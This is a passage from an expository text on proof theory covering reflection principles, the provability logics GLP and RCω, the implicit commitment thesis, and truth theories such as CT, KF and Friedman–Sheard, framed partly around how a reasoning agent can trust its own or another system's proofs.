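Turing conjectured that his progressions could reach every true arithmetical sentence, not only the Π₁ ones. Feferman refuted this for local reflection but proved that, for every true arithmetical sentence φ, there is a notation along which the progression from PA by uniform reflection proves φ.

Few logicians know Feferman's original proof, which is very intricate. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), the proof uses reflection to simulate the ω-rule, which allows ∀x φ(x) to be inferred from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a much simpler proof in three steps.

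1. For every arithmetical sentence φ, there is a computable ordering that is well-founded exactly when φ is true. To build it, one considers a tree of finite attempts to make φ false. If φ is false, the attempts can continue forever along some branch, which gives an infinite descending sequence in the ordering.
2. PA plus the principle of induction along this ordering proves φ.
3. Iterating uniform reflection along the ordering, with one extra step at the end, proves the induction principle.

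Löb's theorem helps the agent in the proof of step 3. Pakhomov and his co-authors write the required lemma as a sentence θ, prove in PA that if PA proves θ then θ holds, and conclude from the theorem that PA proves θ.

Because of step 1, the agent cannot use the theorem as a method. It has no reason to trust the iteration until it knows that the ordering is well-founded, and knowing that is equivalent to knowing φ. Pakhomov and colleagues also determined how long the iterations must be. A Πₙ sentence has n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for all", and a Σₙ sentence starts with "there is" instead. An ordering of type ωⁿ + 1 is enough to prove any true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence, while for each n ≥ 1 some true Π₂ₙ sentence cannot be proved by iterating along any ordering of type ωⁿ or shorter. Thus ω + 1 steps suffice for every true Π₃ sentence, however hard it is to prove by other means,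 so the number of steps does not measure how deep a theorem is.

An agent could instead choose one standard notation in advance. With the notations logicians normally use, the length of an iteration does indicate the strength of the resulting theory. However, Walsh notes that nobody has managed to define what makes a notation "natural". The agent would also end up with a single theory whose axioms a computer can list. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove every true Π₁ sentence, and it cannot prove its own soundness. An agent that always adds reflection along a fixed notation therefore still needs one more reflection principle, which the procedure does not supply.

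### Numbered levels of provability

The modal language can describe stronger and stronger kinds of provability. Giorgi Japaridze's logic GLP, introduced in 1985, has an operator [n] for every number n. According to *Münchhausen provability* (2019), Japaridze interpreted [n] as provability with at most n nested uses of the ω-rule, while modern authors usually read

[n]φ as "T together with all true Πₙ sentences proves φ".

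Π₀ sentences are those a computer can check, and T already proves the true ones, so [0] is the ordinary □. The dual operator ⟨n⟩φ abbreviates ¬[n]¬φ, which means that T + φ is consistent with every true Πₙ sentence. This is equivalent to a claim of partial soundness:

⟨n⟩φ holds if and only if every Πₙ₊₁ theorem of T + φ is true.

For the left-to-right direction, suppose T + φ proves a false Πₙ₊₁ sentence ∀x σ(x). Then σ(k) is false for some number k, so ¬σ(k) is equivalent to a true Πₙ sentence that contradicts T + φ. For the right-to-left direction, if a true Πₙ sentence π contradicts T + φ, then T + φ proves ¬π, which is false and equivalent to a Πₙ₊₁ sentence.

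GLP has the axioms of GL for every operator [n], together with two axioms that link the levels:

- **Monotonicity:** [n]φ → [n+1]φ
- **Negative introspection from above:** ⟨n⟩φ → [n+1]⟨n⟩φ

The rules are modus ponens and necessitation for [0]. Necessitation for every other [n] follows by monotonicity, which holds because each level has all the axioms of the level below. The final axiom holds because ⟨n⟩φ is a Πₙ₊₁ sentence, so if it is true, it is one of the axioms at level n + 1.

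Each level can prove the soundness of the level below:

[n+1]([n]φ → φ).

If [n]φ is true, then [n+1]φ is true by monotonicity, so level n + 1 proves φ and therefore the weaker claim [n]φ → φ. If [n]φ is false, then ⟨n⟩¬φ is true, so level n + 1 proves ⟨n⟩¬φ. This is equivalent to ¬[n]φ, which implies [n]φ → φ.

The same reasoning showed earlier that an agent with both kinds of introspection trusts itself about everything, which leads to a contradiction. The reasoning is harmless here because only the next level detects when a level fails to prove a sentence. The Löb axiom still applies within each level, so level n proves [n]φ → φ only if it proves φ.

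No machine can reason at any level above 0, because even a level-1 agent has every true Π₁ sentence as an axiom. These include "this program never halts" for every program that never halts, and no computer can list them all. However, an ordinary agent can reason about the higher levels, and it can adopt the single sentence ⟨n⟩⊤, where ⊤ is any tautology, as a new axiom. The resulting theory T + ⟨n⟩⊤ is computable and proves □A → A for every Πₙ₊₁ sentence A.

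Weaver's machine therefore needs very little extra strength to accept some reports. Suppose its assistant uses T and reports a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, while the machine uses T plus the axiom "T is consistent". If the conjecture had a counterexample, T could verify it by calculation and so refute the conjecture. T would then prove both the conjecture and its negation, contradicting the machine's extra axiom. The machine can therefore conclude that the conjecture is true without reading the proof. The same argument works for any Π₁ sentence, but the machine still could not trust an assistant that used the machine's own axioms.

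GLP is exactly the logic of these operators for sound theories, but it is harder to use than GL because the method of refuting formulas with small Kripke models fails. In a model for GLP, each operator [n] needs its own accessibility relation Rₙ. If world x sees y by R₁, then by monotonicity x also sees y by R₀. By the last axiom, y must then see, by R₀, everything that x sees by R₀, including y itself. But under the Löb axiom no world can see itself. So R₁ is empty in every frame for GLP, which makes [1]⊥ true in every frame, although GLP does not prove it. *Provability Models* (2025) describes one of several replacements for Kripke frames that restore completeness.

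### A calculus in which formulas are theories

Uniform reflection amounts to the infinite list ⟨0⟩⊤, ⟨1⟩⊤, ⟨2⟩⊤, .... No single arithmetical sentence is equivalent to the whole list, so GLP has no operator for it. *Positive provability logic for uniform reflection principles* (Beklemishev, 2013) solves this by letting formulas stand for theories instead of sentences. The variable p stands for any theory that contains PA, possibly with infinitely many axioms. ⊤ stands for PA, and p ∧ q combines the axioms of p and q.

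Negation has no place in this language. To deny an infinite theory is to claim that at least one of its axioms is false, and in general no set of axioms expresses that. Implications inside formulas go for the same reason. What remains is conjunction and the diamonds, written simply as 0, 1, 2, ... and ω:

- nA is PA plus the statement that every Πₙ₊₁ theorem of A is true;
- ωA is PA plus the full uniform reflection principle for A.

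The expression A ⊢ B means that PA proves that theory A contains theory B. Besides the obvious rules for ⊢ and ∧, the calculus RCω has the following principles, where α and β are numbers or ω:

- if A ⊢ B, then αA ⊢ αB;
- ααA ⊢ αA;
- αA ⊢ βA, if α > β;
- αA ∧ βB ⊢ α(A ∧ βB), if α > β;
- ωA ⊢ A.

The last principle is special to ω. Full reflection for A implies every theorem φ of A, because PA proves that A proves φ and reflection then yields φ. By contrast, 0A expresses only the consistency of A, which does not imply A's axioms.

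A short derivation shows how a higher diamond absorbs repetitions of a lower one.

1. 1⊤ ⊢ 0⊤, since 1 > 0.
2. 1⊤ ⊢ 1⊤ ∧ 0⊤, from line 1.
3. 1⊤ ⊢ 1(⊤ ∧ 0⊤), by the fourth principle.
4. 1⊤ ⊢ 10⊤, because ⊤ ∧ 0⊤ ⊢ 0⊤.
5. 1⊤ ⊢ 00⊤, since 1 > 0.

Line 5 means that an agent who accepts the 1-consistency of PA can prove that the theory PA + "PA is consistent" is itself consistent. Repeating lines 2 to 5 gives 000⊤, 0000⊤ and so on, so a single axiom covers every finite step of the progression that adds consistency statements.

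The calculus derives ωp ∧ ωq from ω(p ∧ q), but not the converse. PA therefore cannot prove in general that reflection for each of two theories implies reflection for the theory that combines their axioms.

Beklemishev proved that RCω derives exactly the principles that hold under every arithmetical interpretation of its formulas. Finite Kripke models again suffice, and a computer can decide whether A ⊢ B in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formulas' length. The corresponding problems for GL and GLP are PSPACE-complete, so experts expect them to need far more time. Adding quantifiers to ordinary provability logic makes it undecidable, but *Quantified Reflection Calculus with one modality* (de Almeida Borges and Joosten, 2020) shows that, under the same restriction, a calculus with ∧, ∀ and one diamond is decidable. No formula φ in this calculus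 implies its own consistency (φ ⊢ ◇φ), because the right-hand side of a derivable sequent never has more nested diamonds than the left.

The version without ω, called RC, also helps with the choice of notation, because its formulas without variables, such as 10⊤ and 21⊤, denote the ordinals below ε₀. These notations come from the reflection principles themselves, so nobody can build Goldbach's conjecture into them. *Reflection calculus and conservativity spectra* (Beklemishev, 2018) extends RC to express every iteration of a numbered reflection principle up to any ordinal below ε₀.

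### Endless descending sequences

Each theory in a progression proves the soundness of earlier ones. The hierarchy would need no starting point if it ran downwards forever, with each theory proving reflection for the next. Alexander's ordinal argument rules this out for machines that know each other's programs and full soundness. Whether the hierarchy can descend forever is a less simple question when each theory proves only a limited degree of soundness for the next.

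Such sequences exist for plain consistency. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Solovay found a computable sequence of sound extensions of PA in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. However, PA cannot prove this property of any computable sequence of consistent theories.

Albert Visser built a sequence in which each theory even proves full uniform reflection for the next. Let ZF be standard set theory without the axiom of choice, and define Tₙ as follows:

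- if none of the numbers 0 to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, Tₙ is PA + RFN(Tₙ₊₁);
- otherwise, Tₙ is PA.

If ZF is consistent, the sequence never reaches PA. To show that T₀ is consistent, Łełyk and Walsh first suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then the sequence stops after finitely many steps, so T₀ is a finite iteration of reflection over PA, which is consistent. This argument can be carried out in ZF. So if T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could verify that inconsistency by calculation and then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

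But all the theories in the sequence are unsound. Each proves that such a sequence must stop somewhere, and it stops only if ZF is inconsistent, so each proves that ZF is inconsistent. Visser's example also shows that adding reflection is not a reliable test of soundness, because T₁ is unsound, yet T₁ + RFN(T₁) is the consistent theory T₀.

A theory is m-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πₘ sentence. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh showed that there is an infinite computable sequence of 1-consistent theories that each prove the 1-consistency of the next, but no such sequence for 2-consistency. Let D be the statement that some program lists an infinite sequence of extensions of PA in which the first theory is 2-consistent and each theory proves the 2-consistency of the next. The proof that D is false is as follows.

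1. Suppose D is true. The fact that each theory from the second onwards proves the 2-consistency of its successor has the form "for every n there is a proof", so it is a true Π₂ sentence.
2. The first theory is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with this sentence. It also proves that the second theory is 2-consistent.
3. Together these say that the sequence starting from the second theory satisfies D. So the first theory is consistent with D, and therefore so is PA.
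4. PA + D can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves its own consistency. It is therefore inconsistent, and PA refutes D.

A 1-consistent theory may contradict a true Π₂ sentence, so step 2 fails for 1-consistency.

In December 2025, Łełyk and Walsh answered the question of whether slightly non-computable sequences could do better. The answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence, because each theory has to refer to the next one through that description. For extensions of PA and any m ≥ 2, their results are:

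| What the formula specifies for each n | Sequences of m-consistent theories exist with a description that is | None exist with a description that is |
|---|---|---|
| the axioms of the nth theory | Πₘ₋₁ | Σₘ₋₁ |
| a program that lists those axioms | Πₘ | Σₘ |

For m = 2, a Π₁ description of the axioms is enough, which is just beyond what a computer can list. A formula that specifies programs must be more complex. In both cases, a line of machines that each appoint their successor could not generate such a sequence by following a program.

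### Theories without computable axioms

Gödel's second theorem assumes that a computer can list the axioms, which is false for the higher levels of GLP. In 2017 and 2018, Makoto Kikuchi and Taishi Kurahashi, and independently Conden Chao and Payam Seraji, generalized it to extensions of PA with more complex axioms. *On Some Generalizations of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Suzuki and Yokoyama, 2026) refines these results for theories with weaker induction. If a Σₖ₊₁ formula defines the axioms of T and every Πₖ₊₁ theorem of T is true, then T does not prove that all its Πₖ₊₁ theorems are true. The case k = 0 is Gödel's theorem.

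Their short proof reduces the general case to a finite theory.

1. Suppose T proves this claim about its own soundness. The proof uses finitely many axioms φ₁, ..., φⱼ, and we can include enough arithmetic among them.
2. Let F be the finite theory with these axioms and the true sentences "φ₁ is an axiom of T", ..., "φⱼ is an axiom of T". F is consistent. Otherwise T would prove that one of these true sentences is false, and that would be a false Πₖ₊₁ theorem.
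3. F can prove its own consistency. If F were inconsistent, φ₁, ..., φⱼ would prove that one of them is not an axiom of T. By the soundness claim this would be true, but F has axioms to the contrary.
4. F is finite, so Gödel's original theorem applies, and F cannot prove its own consistency.

The theorem still applies to an agent with extra knowledge, but the claim that the agent cannot prove changes. A sound agent with non-computable beliefs can prove its own consistency. Suzuki and Yokoyama give an example, which they credit essentially to Karl-Georg Niebergall. Let S be basic arithmetic plus all true Π₁ sentences, let R be basic arithmetic plus "S is consistent", and let C consist of the theorems that S and R have in common. R proves that S is consistent, because this is one of its axioms. S proves that R is consistent, because this is a true Π₁ sentence. Every theorem of C is a theorem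 of both, so S and R each prove that C is consistent, and therefore C proves it too. C is sound, but by the generalised theorem it does not prove that all its Π₂ theorems are true.

### Does accepting a theory commit the agent to its soundness?

No proof in T can justify the step from T to T + RFN(T), but many logicians regard accepting T as reason enough to take it. The philosopher Walter Dean named this view the implicit commitment thesis, which says that anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is thereby committed to further statements in its language that the axioms do not imply. In *Reflecting on believability*, Głowacki and Łełyk (2024) distinguish a stronger reading, on which accepting T obliges the agent to accept the further statements, from a weaker one, on which it only entitles the agent to do so. An agent that wants to extend its theory needs only the entitlement.

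The usual argument for the implicit commitment thesis is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so everything provable is true. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) accepts the thesis but raises two objections to this argument. The argument depends on a disputed theory of truth, and once the agent has that theory, reflection follows by ordinary proof, so the commitment is no longer implicit.

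He proposes an argument from certainty instead. Suppose someone has no mathematical grounds for doubting the axioms of T but does have grounds for doubting □φ → φ. Then there must be a mathematically plausible scenario in which φ is provable from the axioms but false. Since φ follows from the axioms, one of them would also have to be false in that scenario. But there is no plausible scenario in which an axiom is false, so the person has no grounds for doubting □φ → φ either.

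One weak point in the argument is its use of "provable". In models of PA + "PA is inconsistent", all of PA's axioms hold and so does □(0 = 1), because a nonstandard number codes the "proof". Brauer can reasonably reply that such models are not plausible scenarios for the natural numbers. But PA's axioms do not exclude them, so the certainty must come from an understanding of "finite proof" that goes beyond the axioms. A human mathematician has that understanding, but it is less clear that an agent whose only beliefs are the theorems of T does.

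Brauer adds the condition that the person must grasp and accept the axioms under a particular description. This excludes Turing's trick, because someone who accepts the axioms of T_ω as usually described is not committed to the consistency of L, even if the two have the same axioms, unless they know that the descriptions agree.

Dean objects that some philosophies of mathematics justify one theory and nothing stronger. He calls such theories epistemically stable. His two examples are William Tait's account of finitism, which allows only reasoning that does not assume infinite totalities, and Daniel Isaacson's view that PA has a special status among theories of arithmetic. If accepting PA committed Isaacson to the consistency of PA, his reasons for PA would also be reasons for a stronger theory, and PA would not be the natural stopping point he takes it to be. Brauer replies that finitists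 do not meet his condition, because they cannot recognise any description of the whole finitist theory as a description of what they accept. He concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the thesis in full generality, but defends a slightly weaker version for agents like us.

Nicolai and Piazza propose a compromise in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*. On their view, everyone who accepts a theory must accept a fixed core of principles, such as that its non-logical axioms are true. Whether they must also accept reflection depends on their reasons for accepting the theory. A finitist and a set theorist could therefore accept the same axioms and rightly disagree about reflection.

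Formal proposals try to derive the commitment from simpler assumptions. Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, introduced a framework with two principles for the set of commitments that comes with a theory:

- **Invariance:** if a simple procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof of the same sentence in another, and a weak theory can verify this, then the commitments of the first are also commitments of the second.
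- **Reflection:** if a weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms, then ∀x φ(x) is a commitment.

Each principle is harmless alone. Invariance holds if a theory's only commitments are its own theorems, and for theories such as PA the second principle by itself adds nothing that PA cannot prove. Together they imply uniform reflection. Take any formula φ(x), and add to T, for all numbers y and x, the axiom

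if y codes a proof of φ(x), then φ(x).

T already proves each of these sentences, since it decides, for any given y, whether y codes such a proof. Adding them as axioms therefore gives an equivalent list, which by Invariance has the same commitments. All the numerical instances are now axioms, so the Reflection principle commits the agent to the general claim that φ(x) is true whenever it has a proof.

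A defender of Isaacson's view can naturally object that the enlarged list is an artificial way to present T. Someone may accept PA because they understand the induction schema, and accept the extra axioms only because PA proves them one by one. Under Invariance, they count as having accepted the new list as a whole, and the Reflection principle then generalises over it. The derivation does not force reflection on someone who rejects that step, but it shows exactly what they have to reject.

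Cezary Cieśliński's alternative uses a predicate for believable sentences instead of a truth predicate. Głowacki and Łełyk judge it better than its main competitors, partly because it assumes less than the truth-based theories. One of its purposes was to support the view that the notion of truth adds nothing substantial to what we know, but they find that it fails to do this.

If accepting T commits us to RFN(T), the same reasoning applies to T + RFN(T). Łełyk and Nicolai proved that repeating their construction justifies every iteration of uniform reflection below ω², and conjectured that it reaches at least ω^ω. Their proof works in arithmetic, where every number has a numeral. In set theory with a name for every set, the Reflection principle adds nothing, because the names do not occur in the axioms, so a proof of φ for an arbitrary named set is already a proof of φ for all sets.

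## Giving the agent a truth predicate

The agent needs a truth predicate to assert global reflection, the single sentence "everything T proves is true". The agent cannot define such a predicate in its own language.

By Tarski's theorem, no formula of the language can define truth for that language. Suppose some formula True(x) satisfied True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of the language. The diagonal lemma provides a liar sentence λ for which T proves λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝). Together these give True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction.

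*Tarskian Truth Theories over Set Theory* (Enayat, 2026) gives a proof that avoids the diagonal lemma. Suppose a formula S(y, x) means that the formula with code y is true of x. Let R(x) be ¬S(x, x), and let r be the code of R. Then S(r, r) is equivalent to R(r), which is ¬S(r, r). The argument closely resembles Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

Logicians therefore add True to the language as a new symbol and give it axioms. From here on, True φ is short for True(⌜φ⌝).

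### Truth for arithmetical sentences

The simplest axioms are the T-sentences, True φ ↔ φ, one for each arithmetical sentence φ. They are conservative over PA, meaning that adding them to PA proves nothing new about numbers. Any proof uses only finitely many of them, and arithmetic can define truth for finitely many sentences, so replacing True with that definition throughout gives a proof in PA. A conservative addition cannot prove global reflection for PA, which would imply that PA is consistent.

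The T-sentences also fail to prove generalisations, such as the claim that a conjunction is true whenever both its parts are. Tarski's compositional axioms state these directly, for all arithmetical sentences φ and ψ:

- an equation such as 2 + 2 = 4 is true if and only if both sides have the same value;
- True(¬φ) ↔ ¬True φ;
- True(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ True φ ∧ True ψ, and similarly for "or";
- ∀x φ(x) is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n, and similarly for "there is".

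Let CT⁻ be PA with these axioms, where induction applies only to formulas without True, and let CT be the same theory with induction for all formulas.

CT proves that every theorem of PA is true, by induction on the number of lines in a PA proof. A line with free variables counts as true if every substitution of numerals for them gives a true sentence.

1. The logical axioms are true. If φ → (ψ → φ) were false, for example, φ would be true and ψ → φ false, which would make φ false as well.
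2. The basic axioms of PA are true. For x + 0 = x, this is because n + 0 and n have the same value for every n.
3. The induction axioms of PA are true. Take any arithmetical formula φ(x), and suppose that φ(0) is true and that φ(n + 1) is true whenever φ(n) is. By induction on n, φ(n) is true for every n, so ∀x φ(x) is true.
4. The rules preserve truth. If φ and φ → ψ are true, so is ψ, and if φ(n) is true for every n, so is ∀x φ(x).
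5. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof is true.

Steps 3 and 5 apply induction to formulas that contain True. Because φ is a variable in step 3, a single argument covers all of PA's infinitely many induction axioms. For a different T, the agent may also need an axiom stating that all the axioms of T are true. If Weaver's machine reasons in CT and its assistant in PA, the machine can accept any theorem the assistant reports and can state its reason in one sentence.

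### How much induction the proof needs

CT⁻ is conservative over PA. Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan published a model-theoretic proof of nearly the same result in 1981, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody had a finitary proof until 2015.

Some nonstandard models of CT⁻ show what the theory leaves open. In them, True holds of a disjunction

0 ≠ 0 ∨ (0 ≠ 0 ∨ (0 ≠ 0 ∨ ...))

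with a nonstandard number of parts, all of them false. The axiom for "or" removes one part at a time, which never gets to the end, and the theory has no induction with which to cover all the steps at once.

An agent that reasons in CT⁻ can prove that modus ponens preserves truth. It can even adopt the axiom that all of PA's induction axioms are true, and its theory is still conservative. So the usual argument for accepting reflection, that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, tacitly relies on induction for True, which the agent needs to get from single steps to whole proofs.

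Proving global reflection for PA takes only part of the induction for formulas with True. Let CT₀ be CT⁻ plus induction for the formulas with True in which every quantifier has a bound, as in "for all x < t". Over the compositional axioms, this bounded induction is equivalent to global reflection for PA.

To see how global reflection gives induction for True, take a list of sentences φ₀, ..., φₖ. Suppose that φ₀ is true and that each later sentence is true if the one before it is. To show that φₖ is true, let θ(x) be the formula

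(x = 0 ∧ φ₀) ∨ ... ∨ (x = k ∧ φₖ).

PA proves θ(i) ↔ φᵢ for each i up to k, and it proves induction up to k for θ. By global reflection, all these theorems are true, so θ(k) is true, and therefore φₖ is true. The agent lacks induction for True, so it uses the truth of an induction axiom instead. Extending the argument to all bounded formulas takes more work.

The converse is harder to prove because "every instance of this line is true" quantifies over all numbers, so bounded induction does not apply to it. Henryk Kotlarski published a proof in 1986, but around 2012 Richard Heck and Albert Visser found a gap in it. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) showed that CT₀ can at least define another truth predicate for which global reflection holds, and Łełyk closed the gap in 2023. The method, as Enayat explains it, removes the unbounded quantifier. It replaces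 the claim that φ is true for some values of its variables with the claim that the single sentence "there is an x such that φ holds for some values below x" is true.

Many principles that look weaker are also equivalent to global reflection over CT⁻. One is the principle that every true finite disjunction has a true disjunct. The reverse principle, that a disjunction with a true disjunct is true, is conservative.

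Global reflection proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as all the finite iterations of uniform reflection together, a result of Kotlarski's that *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) recounts. An agent can therefore adopt one sentence about truth instead of adding reflection repeatedly to reach the theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on.

### When the agent's theory is set theory

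Enayat's April 2026 paper takes the set theory ZF as its base theory instead of PA. The compositional axioms are again conservative, but several additions behave differently than they do over PA.

| Added to the compositional axioms | Over PA | Over ZF |
|---|---|---|
| induction on the natural numbers for formulas with True | implies global reflection | conservative |
| whatever follows logically from true sentences is true | equivalent to global reflection | conservative |
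| all axioms of the base theory are true | conservative | conservative |
| the previous two together | equivalent to global reflection | equivalent to global reflection |

In arithmetic, the principle that logic preserves truth also shows that PA's axioms are true. Each induction axiom is true because φ(n) follows by logic from φ(0), φ(0) → φ(1), φ(1) → φ(2) and so on. This argument does not show that all of ZF's replacement axioms are true. They state that if a formula assigns one object to each member of a set, those objects also form a set. An agent that believes ZF can therefore accept either that ZF's axioms are true or that logic preserves truth without learning anything new about sets, and only the two claims together prove that ZF is consistent.

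The set-theoretic counterpart of CT₀ is much stronger than global reflection for ZF. It has separation and collection, two of ZF's axiom schemes, for bounded formulas containing True, which are those whose quantifiers range only over members of given sets. It proves that ZF has a model consisting of all sets up to some level of the set-theoretic hierarchy. Global reflection proves that ZF has a model, but if it is consistent, it cannot prove that ZF has one whose natural numbers are the standard ones.

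In ZF with the axiom of choice, global reflection again yields the same theorems about sets as finitely iterated reflection. Whether this holds without choice is an open question.

### Why one truth predicate is not enough

CT proves that PA is sound, but not that CT itself is sound. Its truth predicate applies only to arithmetical sentences, so it does not cover global reflection for PA, which contains True. CT also cannot prove that all its arithmetical theorems are true, since it would then prove its own consistency.

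The agent could add a predicate True₁ for sentences that contain True, then True₂ for sentences that contain True₁, and so on. This is Tarski's hierarchy. At every level the agent still needs another predicate, just as it always needs another axiom under iterated reflection. Visser studied the reversed hierarchy, where each predicate applies to sentences containing only predicates with higher numbers. Every predicate except the first then has another that applies to sentences containing it, but the resulting theory does not hold of the standard natural numbers.

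In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) argued that ordinary claims about truth do not fit such a hierarchy. Suppose Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same of Dean. Each claim is meant to cover the other, so each would need a higher-numbered truth predicate than the other, which is impossible. Yet we can often tell who is right. If Dean has said one other thing about Watergate that is true, Nixon's claim is false. If all of Nixon's other statements about Watergate are also false, Dean's claim is true.

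A single truth predicate for all sentences cannot satisfy every T-sentence, because of the liar sentence. Vann McGee showed in 1992 that keeping every T-sentence that causes no contradiction does not work either. For any arithmetical sentence φ, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence σ equivalent to True σ ↔ φ. The T-sentence True σ ↔ σ is then equivalent to True σ ↔ (True σ ↔ φ), and therefore to φ. An agent could therefore come to accept any sentence that PA cannot refute, including false ones.

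The compositional axioms conflict as well. Choose λ so that it is the sentence ¬True λ itself. If we want both True(True φ) ↔ True φ and True(¬φ) ↔ ¬True φ for all sentences, then

True λ ↔ True(¬True λ) ↔ ¬True(True λ) ↔ ¬True λ.

The Kripke–Feferman theory gives up the axiom for negation, and the Friedman–Sheard theory gives up the axiom for repeated truth.

### Kripke's construction

Kripke lets True be undefined for some sentences. He evaluates complex sentences by Stephen Kleene's rules. A disjunction is true if at least one part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise undefined. A universal sentence is true if all its instances are true, false if at least one is false, and otherwise undefined. The negation of an undefined sentence is undefined.

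At stage 0, True is undefined for every sentence. The sentence 1 + 1 = 2 is already true, since it does not mention truth. At each later stage, True is true of the sentences that were true at the previous stage and false of those that were false. So True applies to 1 + 1 = 2 at stage 1, to True(1 + 1 = 2) at stage 2, and so on. After all the finite stages, stage ω collects their results, and the process continues.

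A sentence keeps any truth value it gains, because under Kleene's rules, defining True for more sentences never changes a value already settled. Since the set of sentences is fixed, the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where nothing changes any more and True φ has the same value as φ for every φ. For arithmetic, this happens at the first ordinal that no computable ordering represents.

The liar sentence λ, which is ¬True λ, never gets a value. If λ is undefined at one stage, True λ is undefined at the next, and so is ¬True λ. Starting from a different stage 0 can lead to other fixed points, but λ has no value in any of them. A sentence τ equivalent to True τ also has no value in the smallest fixed point, but we could consistently start by declaring it either true or false.

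In this language, the sentence "every theorem of PA is true" is true. But if an agent uses classical logic for sentences containing True, it believes λ ∨ ¬λ, which is undefined under Kleene's rules, so "everything I believe is true" is not true. Kripke also mentions Bas van Fraassen's supervaluations, which count a sentence as true if it comes out true however we complete the interpretation of True. Under this scheme, λ ∨ ¬λ is true, and so is the single sentence "every theorem of classical logic is true", but a disjunction can be true without either part being true.

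Kripke did not think he had escaped the hierarchy altogether. We can see from outside the fixed-point language that the liar sentence λ is not true, but the language itself cannot express this, because ¬True λ is undefined there.

### The Kripke–Feferman theory

An agent cannot carry out infinitely many stages, but it can adopt axioms that describe the fixed point. The Kripke–Feferman theory, KF, has classical logic, full induction, and separate axioms for when a sentence is true and when its negation is, including:

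- True(True φ) ↔ True φ
- True(¬True φ) ↔ True(¬φ)
- True(¬(φ ∧ ψ)) ↔ True(¬φ) ∨ True(¬ψ)

A common version of KF adds the axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation, which makes True φ → φ provable for every sentence φ. The proof works up from simple sentences to complex ones, establishing True(¬φ) → ¬φ at the same time. The case special to KF is where φ is True ψ. True(True ψ) gives True ψ by the first axiom, while True(¬True ψ) gives True(¬ψ) by the second, so ψ is not true, by the added axiom.

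The liar comes out as follows.

1. True λ ↔ True(¬λ), by the second axiom, because λ is ¬True λ.
2. λ and ¬λ are not both true.
3. ¬True λ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. λ, because line 3 is λ.

The agent asserts both λ and that λ is not true. Kripke explains how this can happen. We can "close off" the fixed point by letting True be false of every sentence that is not true there, which makes ¬True λ true in the new, classical language. But True still describes the old language. KF's axioms hold in the closed-off language over the standard numbers, so KF is sound in that sense.

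Yet the agent disproves the claim that everything it believes is true, which is how it would express its own soundness. It could derive □φ → φ from □φ → True φ and True φ → φ if it had both. It has True φ → φ for every φ, but it refutes □φ → True φ when φ is λ, because it proves λ, and therefore □λ, and also proves ¬True λ. It also cannot infer True φ from a proof of φ, because its proof of λ would then give True λ, which contradicts ¬True λ.

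KF does far better with other theories. It can define the truth predicate at every level of Tarski's hierarchy below the ordinal ε₀, so the agent can affirm the soundness of PA, of CT, and so on up the hierarchy. Feferman proposed KF to make explicit, with a single truth predicate, what someone who accepts PA is committed to.

Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten removed the mismatch between what the agent asserts and what it calls true by using a three-valued logic for both. Their theory, PKF, no longer proves the liar sentence, but it proves fewer theorems about numbers than KF.

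### The Friedman–Sheard theory

The Friedman–Sheard theory, FS, applies the compositional axioms to all sentences, including those with True, so exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true. Its induction also covers formulas with True. In place of an axiom linking φ to True φ, it has two rules:

- from a theorem φ, infer True φ;
- from a theorem True φ, infer φ.

*Development Processes* (2025) counts it among the theory's virtues that FS proves φ exactly when it proves True φ.

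FS neither proves nor refutes the liar sentence λ, because either would lead to a contradiction. If it proved λ, it would prove True λ by the first rule, and hence ¬λ. If it proved ¬λ, it would prove True λ, and hence λ by the second rule. The agent believes that either λ or ¬λ is true, but never learns which. It could not consistently add True φ → φ as an axiom, because True λ → λ implies λ, which leads to the same contradiction. This is Montague's 1963 argument about factivity and necessitation, with True in place of K.

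If we replace B with True, the construction in stages that gave a consistent belief predicate without positive introspection also shows that FS is consistent. Every theorem of FS holds from some finite stage on. Since all the stages use the standard numbers, every arithmetical theorem of FS is true.

For each n, the agent can prove the claim Gₙ that the part of its theory that uses the first rule at most n times in succession is sound.

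1. By the first rule, each compositional axiom is true. The induction on proofs used for CT then gives G₀.
2. Given Gₙ, the first rule gives True(Gₙ). By the compositional axioms, True φ is then true for every theorem φ of the nth part.
3. So all the axioms of the next part are true, and the induction on proofs gives Gₙ₊₁.

FS proves each of G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on, but not that Gₙ holds for every n. That general claim would imply that this whole sequence of theories is consistent, and it is the claim of soundness that an agent would want if it may use the rule any number of times.

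### McGee's theorem

FS has a worse problem than missing a generalisation. In 1985 McGee proved that any theory is ω-inconsistent if it contains some basic arithmetic, has the rule "from φ, infer True φ", and proves

- **Consistency:** True(¬φ) → ¬True φ
- **Distribution:** True(φ → ψ) → (True φ → True ψ)
- **Universal inference:** ∀n True φ(ṅ) → True(∀n φ(n))

A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula φ(x), it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and also proves that φ(n) fails for some n. FS meets all of McGee's conditions.

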